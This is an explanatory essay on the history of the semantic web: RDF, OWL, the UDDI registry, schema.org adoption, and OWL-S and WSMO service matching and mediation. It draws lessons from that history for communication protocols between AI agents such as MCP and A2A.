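# What Semantic Web Standardization Teaches About Communication Protocols for AI Agents

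## What was the semantic web, and what was it meant to do for software agents?

The semantic web was a project to publish information on the World Wide Web in a form that programs could interpret, alongside the text and pictures that people read. Researchers and standards bodies pursued it most actively between about 2000 and 2010. They wanted software agents (programs that choose and take actions to carry out a task for someone) to use data and services from organizations that had never coordinated with one another. Most of what they designed for agents saw little use outside research. The aim has since returned with agents that run on language models. Technology companies have published new protocols for these agents (agreed rules for the form, order and handling of messages between programs), and the engineers who use them face several of the problems that the earlier researchers worked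 on.

*The Semantic Web* (Berners-Lee, Hendler and Lassila, 2001) brought the plan to a wide public in the May 2001 issue of *Scientific American*. The article opens with a story in which Lucy's mother needs a course of physical therapy. Lucy uses a handheld browser at the doctor's office to ask her agent to arrange it. The agent gets details of the prescribed treatment from the doctor's agent and collects lists of providers. It keeps those that are covered by the mother's insurance, within 20 miles of her home, and rated very good or better by trusted rating services. It then compares their free appointments with the schedules of Lucy and her brother Pete, who will share the driving.

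Pete dislikes the plan because the hospital is across town and he would be driving back in rush hour. He has his own agent search again with stricter preferences, and Lucy's agent passes on the data it has already sorted. The new plan uses a nearer clinic but comes with two warnings: Pete must move a few minor appointments, and the insurer's list does not include the clinic under physical therapists. The agent reports that it has confirmed the clinic's status by other means, and that night Pete has it explain how.

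Nobody in the story fills in a form and, more importantly, no programmer has written software for this particular doctor, insurer and clinic. Berners-Lee and his co-authors expected agents to exchange data even when nobody had designed them to work together, provided the data included a description of their meaning. They thought this possible without the artificial intelligence of science fiction, because the meaning would be encoded in the web page and the agent would not have to work it out. The clinic's office manager, who had never taken a computer science course, would encode it with off-the-shelf software. Much of the later argument about the semantic web concerns whether people like the office manager would do this work.

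### The appointment in four lines of data

The authors' example of a marked-up page belongs to the Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic, whose booking program takes a range of dates and returns free times. A *schema* is a specification of which fields a message or record has and what type of value each may hold. For a request to the booking program it might read:

`AppointmentRequest: from = date (yyyy-mm-dd), to = date (yyyy-mm-dd)`

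With this schema, the clinic's program can reject a request that has no end date or has "next Tuesday" in a date field. But the schema doesn't specify whether the free times are for a first consultation or a therapy session.

Facts about the clinic need another format. RDF, the Resource Description Framework, is the web standard that states facts as subject, relation and object:

`<Hartman and Strauss Physio Clinic> <employs> <Dr. Hartman>`

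The English phrases are a convenience. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) sets many of the Web's standards. In the working examples of its *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026), the subject and the relation are identifiers in the style of web addresses, and the object is either another identifier or a plain value such as a date. Identifiers let separate sites refer to the same thing. If a professional register uses the clinic's identifier for Dr. Hartman, a program can join the register's facts to the clinic's without guessing whether two people share a name.

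An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things, their relations and rules from which a program can draw conclusions. OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the web standard for writing ontologies in formal logic. It arrived three years after the article. In OWL a kind of thing is a class, and a class definition, paraphrased here from OWL's own notation, could be:

`PhysioClinic = a Clinic that employs at least one Physiotherapist`

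A simpler companion standard, RDF Schema, can express only half of this: that every physio clinic is a clinic. Scherp, Groener and colleagues, in *Semantic Web*, a survey from 2024, list among OWL's additions the equivalence of classes, the power to declare that two classes have no members in common, and limits on how many values a relation may take. Equivalence is the addition that counts here, because it works in both directions. Anything that meets the conditions belongs to the class, whether or not anyone has labelled it, and so a program can make this inference:

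`X is a Clinic; X employs Dr. Hartman; Dr. Hartman is a Physiotherapist ⇒ X is a PhysioClinic`

No page needs to contain the conclusion. This kind of inference could explain the second warning in the story, where the insurer's list omits the clinic and the agent settles the matter from other data. Berners-Lee and colleagues also wanted agents to provide these derivations as "proofs" that another program could check, with digital signatures to show who had made each underlying statement. Pete could use the proof to see exactly how the agent found the clinic, but the conclusion would be only as reliable as its premises. If Dr. Hartman left last year and nobody updated the page, the agent would still reach the same conclusion.

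### Transport, structure and meaning

Lucy's agent and the clinic's booking program have to agree on three things. *Transport* covers which network protocol carries the request, what address it goes to, and how the reply comes back. *Structure* is the message's fields and their types, which a schema can specify. *Meaning* is what the terms refer to, for instance whether "in-plan" means that the insurer covers something at this clinic or that it covers this treatment.

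The levels differ most in how they fail. When two programs disagree about transport, no reply comes. When they disagree about structure, a program that checks its input rejects the message, for example because a date is written 04/05/2001 and the schema calls for yyyy-mm-dd. A disagreement about meaning may produce no error at all. In an example from the 2001 article, a business hires clowns to deliver balloons to its customers on their birthdays. The clown agency copies the addresses from the business's database, and every record arrives with a well-formed address, but these are billing addresses, many of them post office boxes, so the clowns end up entertaining postal workers.

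XML, the text format used for much of the data exchange at the time, could not have prevented this. It lets anyone invent a tag such as "address" and nest it inside other tags, but it doesn't define what the tags mean. The semantic web was meant to give each concept its own identifier, so that a program wouldn't confuse a billing address with a street address. But different identifiers can also refer to the same concept. If one database has a "zip code" and another a "postal code", a program that treats them as unrelated will miss matches. An ontology can fix this by stating that the two terms are equivalent, but someone has to notice the equivalence and write it down first.

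*On the Historic Roots of Agentic AI in Semantic Web Services* (Polleres, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) divides the subject more finely, comparing old and new systems on messaging, description, discovery, composition and mediation. Messaging is mostly transport. Description covers structure and, if it is formal enough, meaning. Mediation is translation between two parties that have not agreed on the same terms or message structures. Discovery (finding a suitable service) and composition (combining several) depend on all of these, since an agent can hardly choose between two clinics' services if it cannot tell what either one offers.

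### The arithmetic of a shared vocabulary

A common vocabulary is appealing partly because it can reduce the number of mappings needed to exchange data. If n parties each use their own terms and any two may need to exchange data, translating between every pair takes n(n−1)/2 mappings. If each party instead maps its terms to one common vocabulary, n mappings are enough, which is fewer when there are more than three parties. With 20 parties, that is 20 mappings instead of 190, and adding another party takes one new mapping instead of 20.

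The count overstates the advantage of a shared vocabulary in two ways. It leaves out the work of agreeing on the vocabulary and keeping it up to date, which turned out to cause most of the trouble. It also assumes that every pair needs to communicate. If one insurer deals with 19 clinics that never deal with each other, it needs only 19 mappings, and a shared vocabulary would not reduce that number. The case for a shared vocabulary is strongest when nobody knows in advance who will need to communicate with whom, as in the 2001 scenario.

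The semantic web was not meant to have a single vocabulary either. Earlier knowledge systems had required everyone to share one definition of "parent" or "vehicle", a form of central control that Berners-Lee and colleagues called stifling. They expected many ontologies, linked by statements of equivalence. The number of mappings stays fairly low if there are only a few ontologies. If each of 20 parties uses one of four ontologies, and every pair of ontologies has a mapping, the total is 20 plus 6, or 26 mappings. If every party writes its own ontology, the total goes back to the original 190. In its primer, W3C advises authors to reuse existing terms before inventing new ones, because a vocabulary gains value as more people use it. For the same reason, a new vocabulary is worth very little to its first adopters.

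### From RDF to A2A

RDF is older than the article. A W3C working group produced a first public draft in October 1997. Dublin Core, an initiative that maintains a widely used vocabulary for describing documents, dates the first finished standard to 1999 and its replacement to 2004. OWL also became a standard in 2004. Work on RDF has continued, and W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) went out for wide review in April 2026.

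Over the same years, large software vendors, including Microsoft, IBM and SAP, were building *web services*, a family of standards that let one company's programs call another's. Polleres and colleagues give the main dates. SOAP, for messages, became a W3C standard in 2003. WSDL, for describing a service's operations and the format of its messages, reached version 2.0 in 2007. UDDI, for searchable directories of services called registries, dates from about 2002. These standards covered how messages were transported and structured, but programmers at each end still had to work out what the messages meant. *Semantic web services* were an attempt to add meaning by describing online services with ontologies, so that agents could find and combine them automatically. The two main proposals went to W3C in 2004 and 2005, and work on both ceased around 2008.

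By then many researchers had moved to *linked data*, a more modest programme from 2006. Under its principles, as Scherp and colleagues summarize them, publishers should name things with web identifiers, return useful data when someone looks up an identifier, and link to other people's identifiers. Publishers could do this without writing elaborate logic. In 2011 the large search engines launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for marking up web pages.

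Interest in software agents returned with language models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects AI applications to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks. In the 2026 version of *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues give a rough measure of the change in attention, based on a search of an index of scholarly work. The phrase "semantic web service" peaked in 2008, at about 143 of every 100,000 computer science publications, while "agentic AI" stood at about 807 in the first five months of 2026. These counts are weak evidence of what anyone deployed.

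Lassila and Hendler, two of the original article's three authors, returned to it with Hogan for its twenty-fifth anniversary. Their paper, *Unrethinking the Semantic Web*, concedes that Lucy and Pete's Web remains just out of reach and denies that current "agentic" systems really act independently on anyone's behalf. In the interview *From the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2026), Lassila adds that true autonomy will require planning techniques as well as ontologies. Some of this disagreement is about what the word "agent" means, since Lucy would call a program that booked the therapy sessions an agent however it did its planning.

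### Three explanations for the stall

Hogan and colleagues point out that every Adobe document contains RDF metadata, that most websites now embed structured data in an RDF-based format, and that biomedicine relies on hundreds of ontologies. But the open Web of the scenario, where an agent can act on an unfamiliar clinic's page, never arrived. Proposed explanations fall into three groups.

One explanation is that the people who held the data had no incentive to annotate it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revitalizing the Semantic Web* (2026), a policy commentary, uses the example of the office manager, who was expected to do unpaid work for a reader that did not yet exist.

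Another explanation is brittleness. Formal descriptions took a lot of work to write and were hard to agree on at scale, and the programs that read them could not handle anything the descriptions left out. Petrova and colleagues think the main bottleneck was that agents of the time lacked the general reasoning ability to do anything valuable enough to make people adopt complicated standards.

The remaining explanation is governance, meaning who writes a standard, who may change it and whether those people also run the systems that would have to use it. The vendors behind the web services specifications sold the software that implemented them. Semantic web services were funded mainly by the US defence research agency DARPA, the European Commission and national research bodies in Europe. The companies whose services needed describing had no comparable stake in the result.

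## Which shared vocabularies were adopted, and why those?

"Stalled" describes some efforts of this period much better than others. A public registry of web services filled up with dead entries and closed after five years. Linked data was adopted in libraries, government and the life sciences, but little elsewhere. Some specialist ontologies came into everyday use in their fields. Schema.org, which required the least logic of its users, spread across a large part of the Web.

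### The registry that closed

The companies behind UDDI, the standard for directories of web services, announced the project in September 2000 and soon opened a free public registry. At the launch, eWeek compared it to the yellow pages, where businesses would list their own services and look up those of others. IBM, Microsoft and SAP stopped accepting entries on 12 January 2006. Their closing notice, *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition* (OASIS), reports over 50,000 entries and says the main goal had always been to prove that the specifications worked. Tilkov (2005), in *UDDI Public Cloud Discontinued*, called this "pure revisionist history", and the launch coverage supports him.

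The number of invalid entries had been growing for years. For *A Survey of Public Web Services*, Kim and Rosu checked a public registry every week from August 2003 to January 2004. It listed about 1,200 services. (The closing notice has a much larger total, which may be because UDDI also holds records about companies.) The description files for about 67% of the services could not be retrieved. Over the six months, the number of registrations rose slightly while the number of valid ones fell.

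In *Investigating Web Services on the World Wide Web*, Al-Masri and Mahmoud repeated the exercise in October 2007, comparing the registries they could still reach with ordinary search engines. Of 1,405 services in the registries, 53% had dead links and only 17% led to a valid service description. The search engines found 3,672 candidates, 80% of them valid. Search engines revisit pages and drop those that have disappeared, but nobody did this for the registries. The search engines were still a poor way to choose a service, because most of the descriptions had little or no documentation.

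The Microsoft blog post *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005) called the closure a tragedy of the commons. Anyone could publish, but nobody paid for quality control, so nobody removed bad entries. The post predicted that companies would keep using UDDI for internal registries.

### Linked data and the Gene Ontology

Linked data was more work to publish. In *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, Guha, Brickley and Macbeth say it produced a lot of open data, often of very high quality, from libraries, government and the life sciences. But publishers had to match their identifiers to other people's, follow complicated rules for web server responses, and choose among many overlapping vocabularies. According to Guha and colleagues, this confined linked data to fields that employ professional information managers. They were promoting a rival approach, schema.org, but the fields where linked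 data took hold fit their explanation. DBpedia, which turns Wikipedia's contents into linked data, is still being released. Its latest version came out in 2025 (OpenLink Software, *Announcing DBpedia Release 2025-06*), although the one before it dates from December 2022.

The Gene Ontology is one of the clearest examples of a specialist ontology that lasted. The teams behind the fruit fly, yeast and mouse genome databases founded it in 1998 because each was describing the same gene functions in its own words. Its terms cover what a gene's product does, which larger process it contributes to, and where in the cell it acts. Professional curators, funded largely by public grants, read research papers and attach the terms to genes. A biologist whose experiment picks out 200 genes can then see which terms appear among them more often than expected by chance. Curation is slow and expensive, but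 the field that pays for it also uses the results.

### How schema.org spread

Guha and colleagues begin their history of schema.org by asking what programs would read the data. Earlier web vocabularies caught on when one popular kind of program used them. Customizable home pages such as My Yahoo used RSS, a format for news headlines, and address books and e-mail programs used vCard, a format for contact details. A vocabulary covering every subject needed a program that also covered every subject, and web search filled that role.

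Yahoo and then Google began adding details from a page's structured data to its *snippet*, the short text under a search result. They covered about ten subjects, such as recipes and events, each with its own vocabulary, and a few hundred thousand sites added the markup. The approach could not grow much further. The vocabularies overlapped, and rival search engines recommended different ones. Most webmasters added no markup, and those who did often got the format wrong. Coping with the errors required complex parsers, which broke as easily as the older programs that scraped data from the page text.

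In June 2011 Bing, Google and Yahoo launched schema.org as a single vocabulary, and Yandex joined them later that year. It grew from 297 classes and 187 relations at launch to 638 classes and 965 relations by 2015. A webmaster could mark up a page once for all these search engines, although each engine still decided how to use the data. *A Web-scale Study of the Adoption and Evolution of the schema.org Vocabulary* (Meusel, Bizer and Paulheim, 2015) searched three public web crawls for schema.org markup in one format, Microdata, and found it on 29,413 sites in 2012, 399,139 in 2013 and 731,573 in 2014. The crawls covered different sites and numbers of pages, so these counts give only a rough idea of growth.

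In 2015, Guha and colleagues reported schema.org markup on 31.3% of a sample of 10 billion pages, up from 22% a year earlier, and estimated that at least 12 million sites used it. All three worked for companies that sponsor schema.org, and part of the sample came from Google's index, but outside counts also show wide use of structured data. Web Data Commons, a project that extracts such data from public crawls, found it on 5.7% of pages in 2010. Brinkmann (2025) gives the project's October 2024 figure as 51.25% of 2.4 billion pages. The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), part of an annual survey of the Web, found structured data on 50% of home pages. The last two figures include every vocabulary, so they can't be compared directly with the 31.3%, but schema.org is the most popular vocabulary in the two leading formats for structured data.

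A site can count as an adopter of a vocabulary while publishing little information with it. In June 2026 schema.org began publishing monthly usage figures from Google's crawl (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) analysed the first batch and found that, of 958 classes, 12 appear on more than 10 million domains and 485 on fewer than 1,000. Many of the top 12, such as WebPage and BreadcrumbList, describe the layout of a site, and PPC Land infers that publishing software adds them automatically. The dataset's documentation, *About Usage Statistics*, warns against dismissing the rare terms, since some belong to specialist fields with few websites.

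Markup about actual goods and businesses has also grown. Brinkmann reports that the number of sites describing products rose from 581,000 in 2017 to 3.3 million in 2024, and the number describing local businesses from 231,000 to 1.5 million. Guha and colleagues attribute much of the adoption to tools such as WordPress and Drupal extensions. The 2001 article expected office managers to encode their pages' meaning with off-the-shelf software, and many now do so, probably without knowing it, when they use these tools.

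### What a publisher gains

A simple model explains much of this record. Suppose that marking up a site costs its owner c, that n applications read the markup, and that each of them brings the owner a gain of b. Publishing is worthwhile only if

nb > c

At the start n is zero, so the left side is zero and nobody publishes markup, however easy it is. Developers have the reverse problem, because an application that reads markup is useless until enough sites publish it.

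Suppose a clinic would pay $400 to have its site marked up, and each application that read the markup would bring in $50 of new business. The clinic would need at least nine applications to make a profit. Suppose also that an application costs $100,000 to build and earns its developer $2 for every marked-up site, so the developer would need more than 50,000 sites. With 60,000 sites and ten applications, each clinic would clear $100 and each developer $20,000, but none of them would gain by going first.

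Search snippets avoided this problem by raising b. A search engine is only one application, but many of the clinic's new patients already arrive through it. If a better snippet brings in $600 of business, nb is 1 × $600, which is more than $400, so the clinic can publish without waiting for other applications. The search engine risked less than a new developer would have, since it was already crawling the pages. Meusel and colleagues name better display in search results as site owners' main motive for adding Microdata, though they did not survey the owners.

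The shared vocabulary reduced the cost of supporting several search engines. Suppose a second and a third search engine would bring in $150 and $100. If each engine required its own vocabulary and the markup for each cost $400, the clinic would write markup only for the first. With a shared vocabulary, it pays $400 once and gains $850. A plugin that writes the markup automatically brings the cost close to zero.

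The model leaves out competition, but a richer snippet attracts clicks partly by taking them from the results around it. If every clinic in town adds markup, they may gain very little as a group, but any clinic that stops using it could still lose patients to the others.

UDDI failed even though registration was free. A company gained little from a correct entry and lost nothing by leaving an outdated one in place. The Gene Ontology is expensive to curate, but research funders pay for it, so the curators don't need each contribution to earn back its cost.

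### Putting the work on the few

The search engines' backing cannot be the whole explanation either, because big companies have also pushed standards that failed. Guha and colleagues attribute part of schema.org's success to its design, above all to the rule that when publishers far outnumber consumers of the data, the consumers should handle the complexity. As a rough illustration, if 12 million sites each save one hour, they save 12 million hours in total, while 20 companies that each spend 100,000 hours cleaning up the data spend 2 million.

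Schema.org's treatment of identifiers is the best example of the rule. Under linked data, every person, place and thing should have a web identifier, and a site may mention tens of thousands of them. Schema.org requires standard identifiers only for its own terms, such as "musician" or "date of birth". There are a few thousand of these, and any one site needs a few dozen at most. A page about the singer Tori Amos can give more details about her instead of an identifier, and the companies that read the page work out whether another site refers to the same person. Publishers can also use the sameAs property to link to a well-known page about her, such as a Wikipedia article, but few have done so.

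Schema.org also relaxed the logic of RDF Schema and OWL by letting a relation apply to several unrelated classes. In RDF Schema and OWL, as Guha and colleagues describe them, a relation can apply to only a single class. Events, reservations and offers can all have a start date, so a careful modeller would have to create a parent class for the three, which Guha and colleagues suggest would get a name like "Temporally Commencable Activity". Schema.org doesn't need the parent class because the start date can apply to all three directly.

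Schema.org based other choices on what webmasters did. It accepted several formats and promoted Microdata, whose designers had tested it on webmasters. Schema.org's documentation consists mostly of examples, since developers tend to copy and edit an example instead of reading a specification. The team published schemas early and added detail once a working application needed it. The team also introduced large vocabularies that no application needed, and later removed some of them.

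With this design, anyone who wants to combine data from many sites has to match up the entities and repair the errors before they can use any of it. A search company had the resources to do this in 2015, but an independent developer building a personal agent would have found it much harder.

### Doctorow's objection

Cory Doctorow (2001) argued in *Metacrap* that a web of reliable descriptions was impossible. He first drafted the essay in the month the *Scientific American* article appeared. He imagined washing-machine makers agreeing on a vocabulary so that shoppers' search agents could compare their products. He listed seven obstacles, beginning with "People lie." Sellers compete for attention, and some will misdescribe their goods if it pays.

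Several of the other obstacles would remain even if everyone were honest. People are lazy, judge their own behaviour poorly, and are careless even when it costs them money. eBay sellers, for example, listed "Plam Pilots", which buyers searching for the correct spelling never saw. No vocabulary is neutral, either. The maker of a small, efficient washing machine wants energy consumption at the top of the hierarchy, while the maker of a flashy one would rather start with colour. Any measure they agree on will favour the products that score well on it.

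Doctorow was right about carelessness, but it did less damage than he expected. Meusel and colleagues report that publishers often use classes and properties that schema.org has never defined, or put defined ones where they don't belong. Automatic tools took over much of the work that people were too lazy to do, and the companies reading the markup tolerated many of the errors.

Lying is a harder problem, and better snippets make it worse, because whatever raises b for an honest clinic also raises it for one that invents five-star reviews. Google's rules require markup to describe content that visitors can see on the page, and its reviewers can remove a site's enhanced results if they find a violation. In 2019 Google also stopped showing review stars for ratings that businesses publish about themselves on their own sites. These measures require the search engine to have other evidence to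 check the markup against and a reward it can withhold. Doctorow trusted evidence that people had not written in order to be found, such as the number of other sites linking to a page, which Google was already using. The adoption figures don't show how well the enforcement works, because they count invented ratings the same as honest ones.

### When Google removed the rewards

If publishers add markup to get better snippets, one might expect them to stop when Google removes those snippets, as it has done several times. Google (2023) ended its special results for how-to pages and restricted those for lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs) to authoritative government and health sites. In November 2024 it dropped the search box that some sites had under their results. Google (2025) withdrew seven more features, including fact-check labels and vehicle listings, saying that they were little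 used and added little for users. Google's *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025) announced further removals that November. The remaining FAQ results disappeared on 7 May 2026.

Much of the markup is still there, according to PPC Land's figures:

| Class in schema.org | What Google did | Domains using it, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SearchAction (site search box) | ended display, November 2024 | over 10 million |
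| FAQPage | restricted 2023, ended May 2026 | 1 to 10 million |
| HowTo | ended display, 2023 | 100,000 to 1 million |
| ClaimReview (fact checks) | ended display, 2025 | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Overall use has also kept rising. JSON-LD, the format Google recommends, was used on 18.1% of websites in January 2018, 41.3% in January 2022 and 52.5% in January 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of structured data formats* (2026). Its share grew about half as much in the second four years as in the first, but the slowdown began before the 2023 withdrawals.

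This is weaker evidence of publishers' enthusiasm than it looks, because once a template produces markup, keeping it takes no work and removing it does. When the FAQ results ended, Google's John Mueller told site owners in a post that there was "No need to change anything", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Drops FAQ Rich Results In Search & Search Console* (2026). The usage dataset also starts only in May 2026, so it can't show whether use of a particular class declined earlier. A better test would be whether sites built from now on include markup that no longer produces rich results. They may have a new reason to, because according to the Web Almanac, Microsoft has confirmed that Bing uses schema.org markup to help its language models interpret pages.

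### Success in another form?

Arguably, the semantic web succeeded under other names. About half of web pages carry structured data, much of it in formats based on RDF. In 2012 Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a collection of linked facts about people, places and things that supplies the information panels beside search results. Schema.org markup is one of its sources. Gmail can read the markup in a restaurant's confirmation e-mail, check the traffic and tell the diner when to leave. Guha and colleagues conclude that meeting the simple needs of web search did more for personal assistants than direct attempts at "languages for intelligent agents". Hogan and colleagues' list of places where RDF is in daily use also supports the view that the semantic web succeeded.

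It is a good case if the aim was to get data published, but the 2001 article went further and proposed an open system in which anyone's agent could use anyone's data. A company's knowledge graph is closer to the opposite. Its staff and software match every new fact to existing records before adding it, and the company decides what outsiders see. Schema.org is more open, but its most prominent users have been a few large firms with the means to clean up the data.

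An agent relying only on public markup could complete part of Lucy's errand. It could find many local clinics and probably their phone numbers, since Brinkmann reports that 77% of sites with local-business markup include one. Where a clinic gives its coordinates, the agent could check that it is within 20 miles. Ratings are also common, but Lucy wanted them from trusted rating services, and a clinic's own page is a poor substitute. Medical markup is less common. According to PPC Land, the class for medical clinics appears on between 10,000 and 100,000 domains worldwide, and most of the detailed medical properties appear on fewer than 1,000. Available appointments change by the hour, so the agent would have to query the clinic's booking program, and a clinic can publish markup without having a program that accepts requests from unknown agents.

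## Why were formal ontologies costly to write and easy to break?

An agent that wants to use an unfamiliar clinic's booking program has to know what the program does, what to send it, and what will change as a result. Ordinary web service descriptions covered only part of this. *Bringing Semantics to Web Services* reports that every input and output in Amazon's description had the type "string", so the types couldn't distinguish an author's name from a postcode. Programmers had to learn the difference from tutorials and sample code. Researchers on semantic web services prototyped most of what an agent would need to work without a programmer, but hardly anyone outside research wrote semantic descriptions, and the logic depended on agreements about meaning that it could not produce.

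### Inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects

The two main proposals were OWL-S, mostly from the United States, and the Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO), mostly from Europe. An OWL-S description has three parts (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, *OWL-S*, 2004). The profile describes what the service does. The process model explains how to use it, step by step if necessary. The grounding links these descriptions to actual message formats and network addresses.

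The profile lists the service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects. Martin and colleagues give the example of a shop that takes a credit card number and expiry date as inputs. The precondition is a valid card, the output is a receipt, and the effect is a charge to the card. An agent needs to distinguish outputs from effects because a receipt is only information, while a charge costs its user money.

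WSMO divides things up in much the same way. De Bruijn, Bussler and colleagues (2005), in *Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO)*, put the parts together as a rule:

`precondition and assumption ⇒ postcondition and effect`

Preconditions and postconditions describe the information the service has before and after it runs, while assumptions and effects describe the state of the world before and after. If the preconditions and assumptions hold, the postconditions and effects should hold once the service has run. A user's goal is written in the same form as a service, so a request describes the service the user wants to find.

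OWL-S service descriptions were harder to write correctly than they looked. OWL-S did not require a service's profile to agree with its process model. Martin and colleagues imagine a service that advertises itself as a travel agent but has the process model of a bookseller. Its description would be valid, so an agent would choose it to book a trip, and the service would then ask for book titles and ISBNs.

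### Matching by class inclusion

*Semantic Matching of Web Services Capabilities* (Paolucci, Kawamura and colleagues, 2002) gives an algorithm for comparing a request with an advertisement. The two match if the service returns every output the requester wants and the requester supplies every input the service needs. Firms that have never dealt with each other will rarely use the same terms, so the algorithm uses the ontology to check whether one term's class includes the other's, rather than looking for identical terms. A program that draws such conclusions is called a *reasoner*.

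In their example ontology, cars are a kind of vehicle, and sedans and station wagons are kinds of car. The algorithm grades each pair of outputs:

| Requested | Advertised | Grade | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sedan | Car | exact | a seller of cars should have every kind listed directly under "car" |
| Station wagon | Vehicle | plug-in | a seller of vehicles probably has some station wagons |
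| Vehicle | Car | subsumes | the seller covers only part of the request |
| Vehicle | Price | fail | neither class includes the other |

The top grade depends on how carefully sellers describe themselves. If a dealer who stocks only station wagons advertises "cars", the algorithm will match the dealer with buyers who want sedans. Paolucci and colleagues also expected some firms to advertise that they provide everything, and hoped grading would rank those firms lower.

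Two services can also have matching inputs and outputs but do different things. A shop that sells treadmills and a dealer who buys used ones might both take a model number and return a price. Evan Wallace of the US standards agency NIST raised this problem in a mailing-list exchange with Paolucci. He asked whether the remedy would be a more detailed ontology of inputs and outputs or a language for preconditions and effects. He thought the detailed ontology could be hard to build with RDF Schema and OWL.

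But more detail could make matching worse. *A Software Framework For Matchmaking Based on Semantic Web Technology* (Li and Horrocks, 2003) describes a prototype for trading computers that used the predecessor of OWL-S. One advertisement named its seller, Georgia, while a buyer's request accepted any seller with a good enough credit rating. The buyer could not have known to ask for Georgia, so neither description included the other, and the reasoner could prove only that the two were compatible. Li and Horrocks had to remove the details of buyers and sellers from the profile to get useful matches.

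Li and Horrocks also measured speed. Before the reasoner could answer requests, it had to place every advertisement in the hierarchy of classes. This took about 50 milliseconds per advertisement with 100 advertisements and 715 milliseconds with 1,500, so the total rose more than 200-fold, from about five seconds to 18 minutes, for 15 times as many advertisements. After that, each request took less than 20 milliseconds, and they thought the method might cope with large markets if new advertisements were added to the finished hierarchy. Looking back in 2026, Polleres and colleagues conclude that complex logical reasoning for discovery did not scale.

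Matching also improved when researchers relied less on logic. In *OWLS-MX*, Klusch, Fries and Sycara compared the wording of descriptions when the logical match failed, and report significantly better results than with logic alone. The wording evidently contained information that the formal classes lacked.

### Two meanings of "delivery date"

Finding one service was only the start, since many errands need several. Preconditions and effects let a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, chain services together. Suppose the physiotherapy clinic from the 2001 article wants a new treadmill installed. Its agent finds a shop and a fitter with these descriptions:

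| | Shop | Fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Input | card number, address | address, DeliveryDate |
| Precondition | card is valid | treadmill delivered on DeliveryDate |
| Output | DeliveryDate | confirmation |
| Effect | card charged; treadmill delivered on DeliveryDate | treadmill installed on DeliveryDate |

The planner can work backwards from the goal. The fitter's effect is an installed treadmill, but the fitter needs a delivery date and a delivered treadmill. The shop provides both and needs only a valid card, which the clinic has. So the plan is to buy the treadmill and then book the fitter for the date the shop returns. Planners of the period could handle far harder problems, including those that required branching plans for steps with uncertain outcomes.

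The shop gives 12 June as the treadmill's delivery date, meaning the day it hands the treadmill to a carrier. The fitter takes the date to mean the day the treadmill reaches the customer. The fitter therefore arrives on 12 June, two days before the treadmill does on 14 June, and charges for the visit.

Each program followed its own rules correctly. The date was well formed, the classes matched exactly, and the plan followed from the descriptions. Li and Horrocks's sample ontology defines a delivery as having exactly one location and one date, and both firms' readings fit that definition.

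The ontology's designers could replace the class with two, DispatchDate and ArrivalDate. The shop's output would then no longer match the fitter's input, and the planner would report that it had no plan. The clinic would no longer pay for a wasted visit, but it would still have no treadmill. The designers would also have to know about the ambiguity beforehand, and there might be others, such as whether a delivery in two parts has the date of the first part or the last. Every shop would have to get each new distinction right.

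### Mediators

WSMO's designers expected firms to go on using different terms, and added *mediators*, reusable components that translate between them. De Bruijn and colleagues define four types:

| Type | Connects |
|---|---|
| ooMediator | ontologies that use different terms |
| ggMediator | goals, so that one can build on another |
| wgMediator | a service and a goal |
| wwMediator | services that exchange messages in different ways |

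In the treadmill case, an ooMediator might contain the rule that the arrival date is two working days after the dispatch date. If the shop gives a date only after payment, and the fitter wants one before quoting a price, a wwMediator would have to reconcile the order of the messages.

*The mediators centric approach to Automatic Web Service Discovery* (2005) points out that two parties with the same knowledge of dates and times may still prefer different ontologies, and argues that OWL's constructs for equality are not enough to align them. For instance, one calendar might store an appointment as a start and an end, and another as a start and a length. No single term in the second calendar is equivalent to "end", so a program has to calculate it from the start and the length.

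Translation was meant to be *declarative*. People would state the correspondences as rules and a reasoner would apply them, so nobody had to program each connection. But the two-day rule is only right for some addresses and some weeks. A better rule would need the carrier, the destination and the public holidays, none of which appear in the shop's description. More seriously, someone has to discover that the shop means the dispatch date, because a reasoner couldn't learn from the two descriptions that a rule was needed.

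A common vocabulary reduces the number of translations between terms, but it helps less with differences in how services exchange messages, because those differences depend on which two services are involved. With 30 shops and 20 fitters, there are 600 possible pairs. Many pairs would share a pattern and could reuse a mediator, but someone would still have to check that they shared it.

W3C's *Team Comment on Web Service Modeling Ontology (WSMO) Submission* (2005) said that mediators appeared to be the proposal's main contribution, but complained that it gave little detail about them. W3C asked which mismatches the mediators covered and requested real use cases. It also noted that WSMO did not build on RDF or OWL and had no connection to WSDL, the existing language for describing web services. Two decades later, Axel Polleres, who co-edited the WSMO specification, and his colleagues concluded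 that mediation by declarative reasoning was solvable in theory but not in practice.

Xuan Shi, a critic on W3C's mailing list for semantic web services, argued that the whole approach was paradoxical because it asked people who could not agree on terms to share an ontology, which is itself a kind of agreement. This criticism is a little unfair to WSMO, which let each firm keep its own ontology. But someone who understands both firms then has to write the agreement into the mediator between their ontologies.

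### Why the work ended around 2008

When work on OWL-S and WSMO stopped, the program built to run WSMO descriptions was still a prototype. Polleres and colleagues say the work stalled because formal descriptions took a lot of expert work to write, which left too few of them for registries and reasoners to be useful. Early web markup had the same problem, but a webmaster could copy an example in minutes, while a service description required someone trained in logic.

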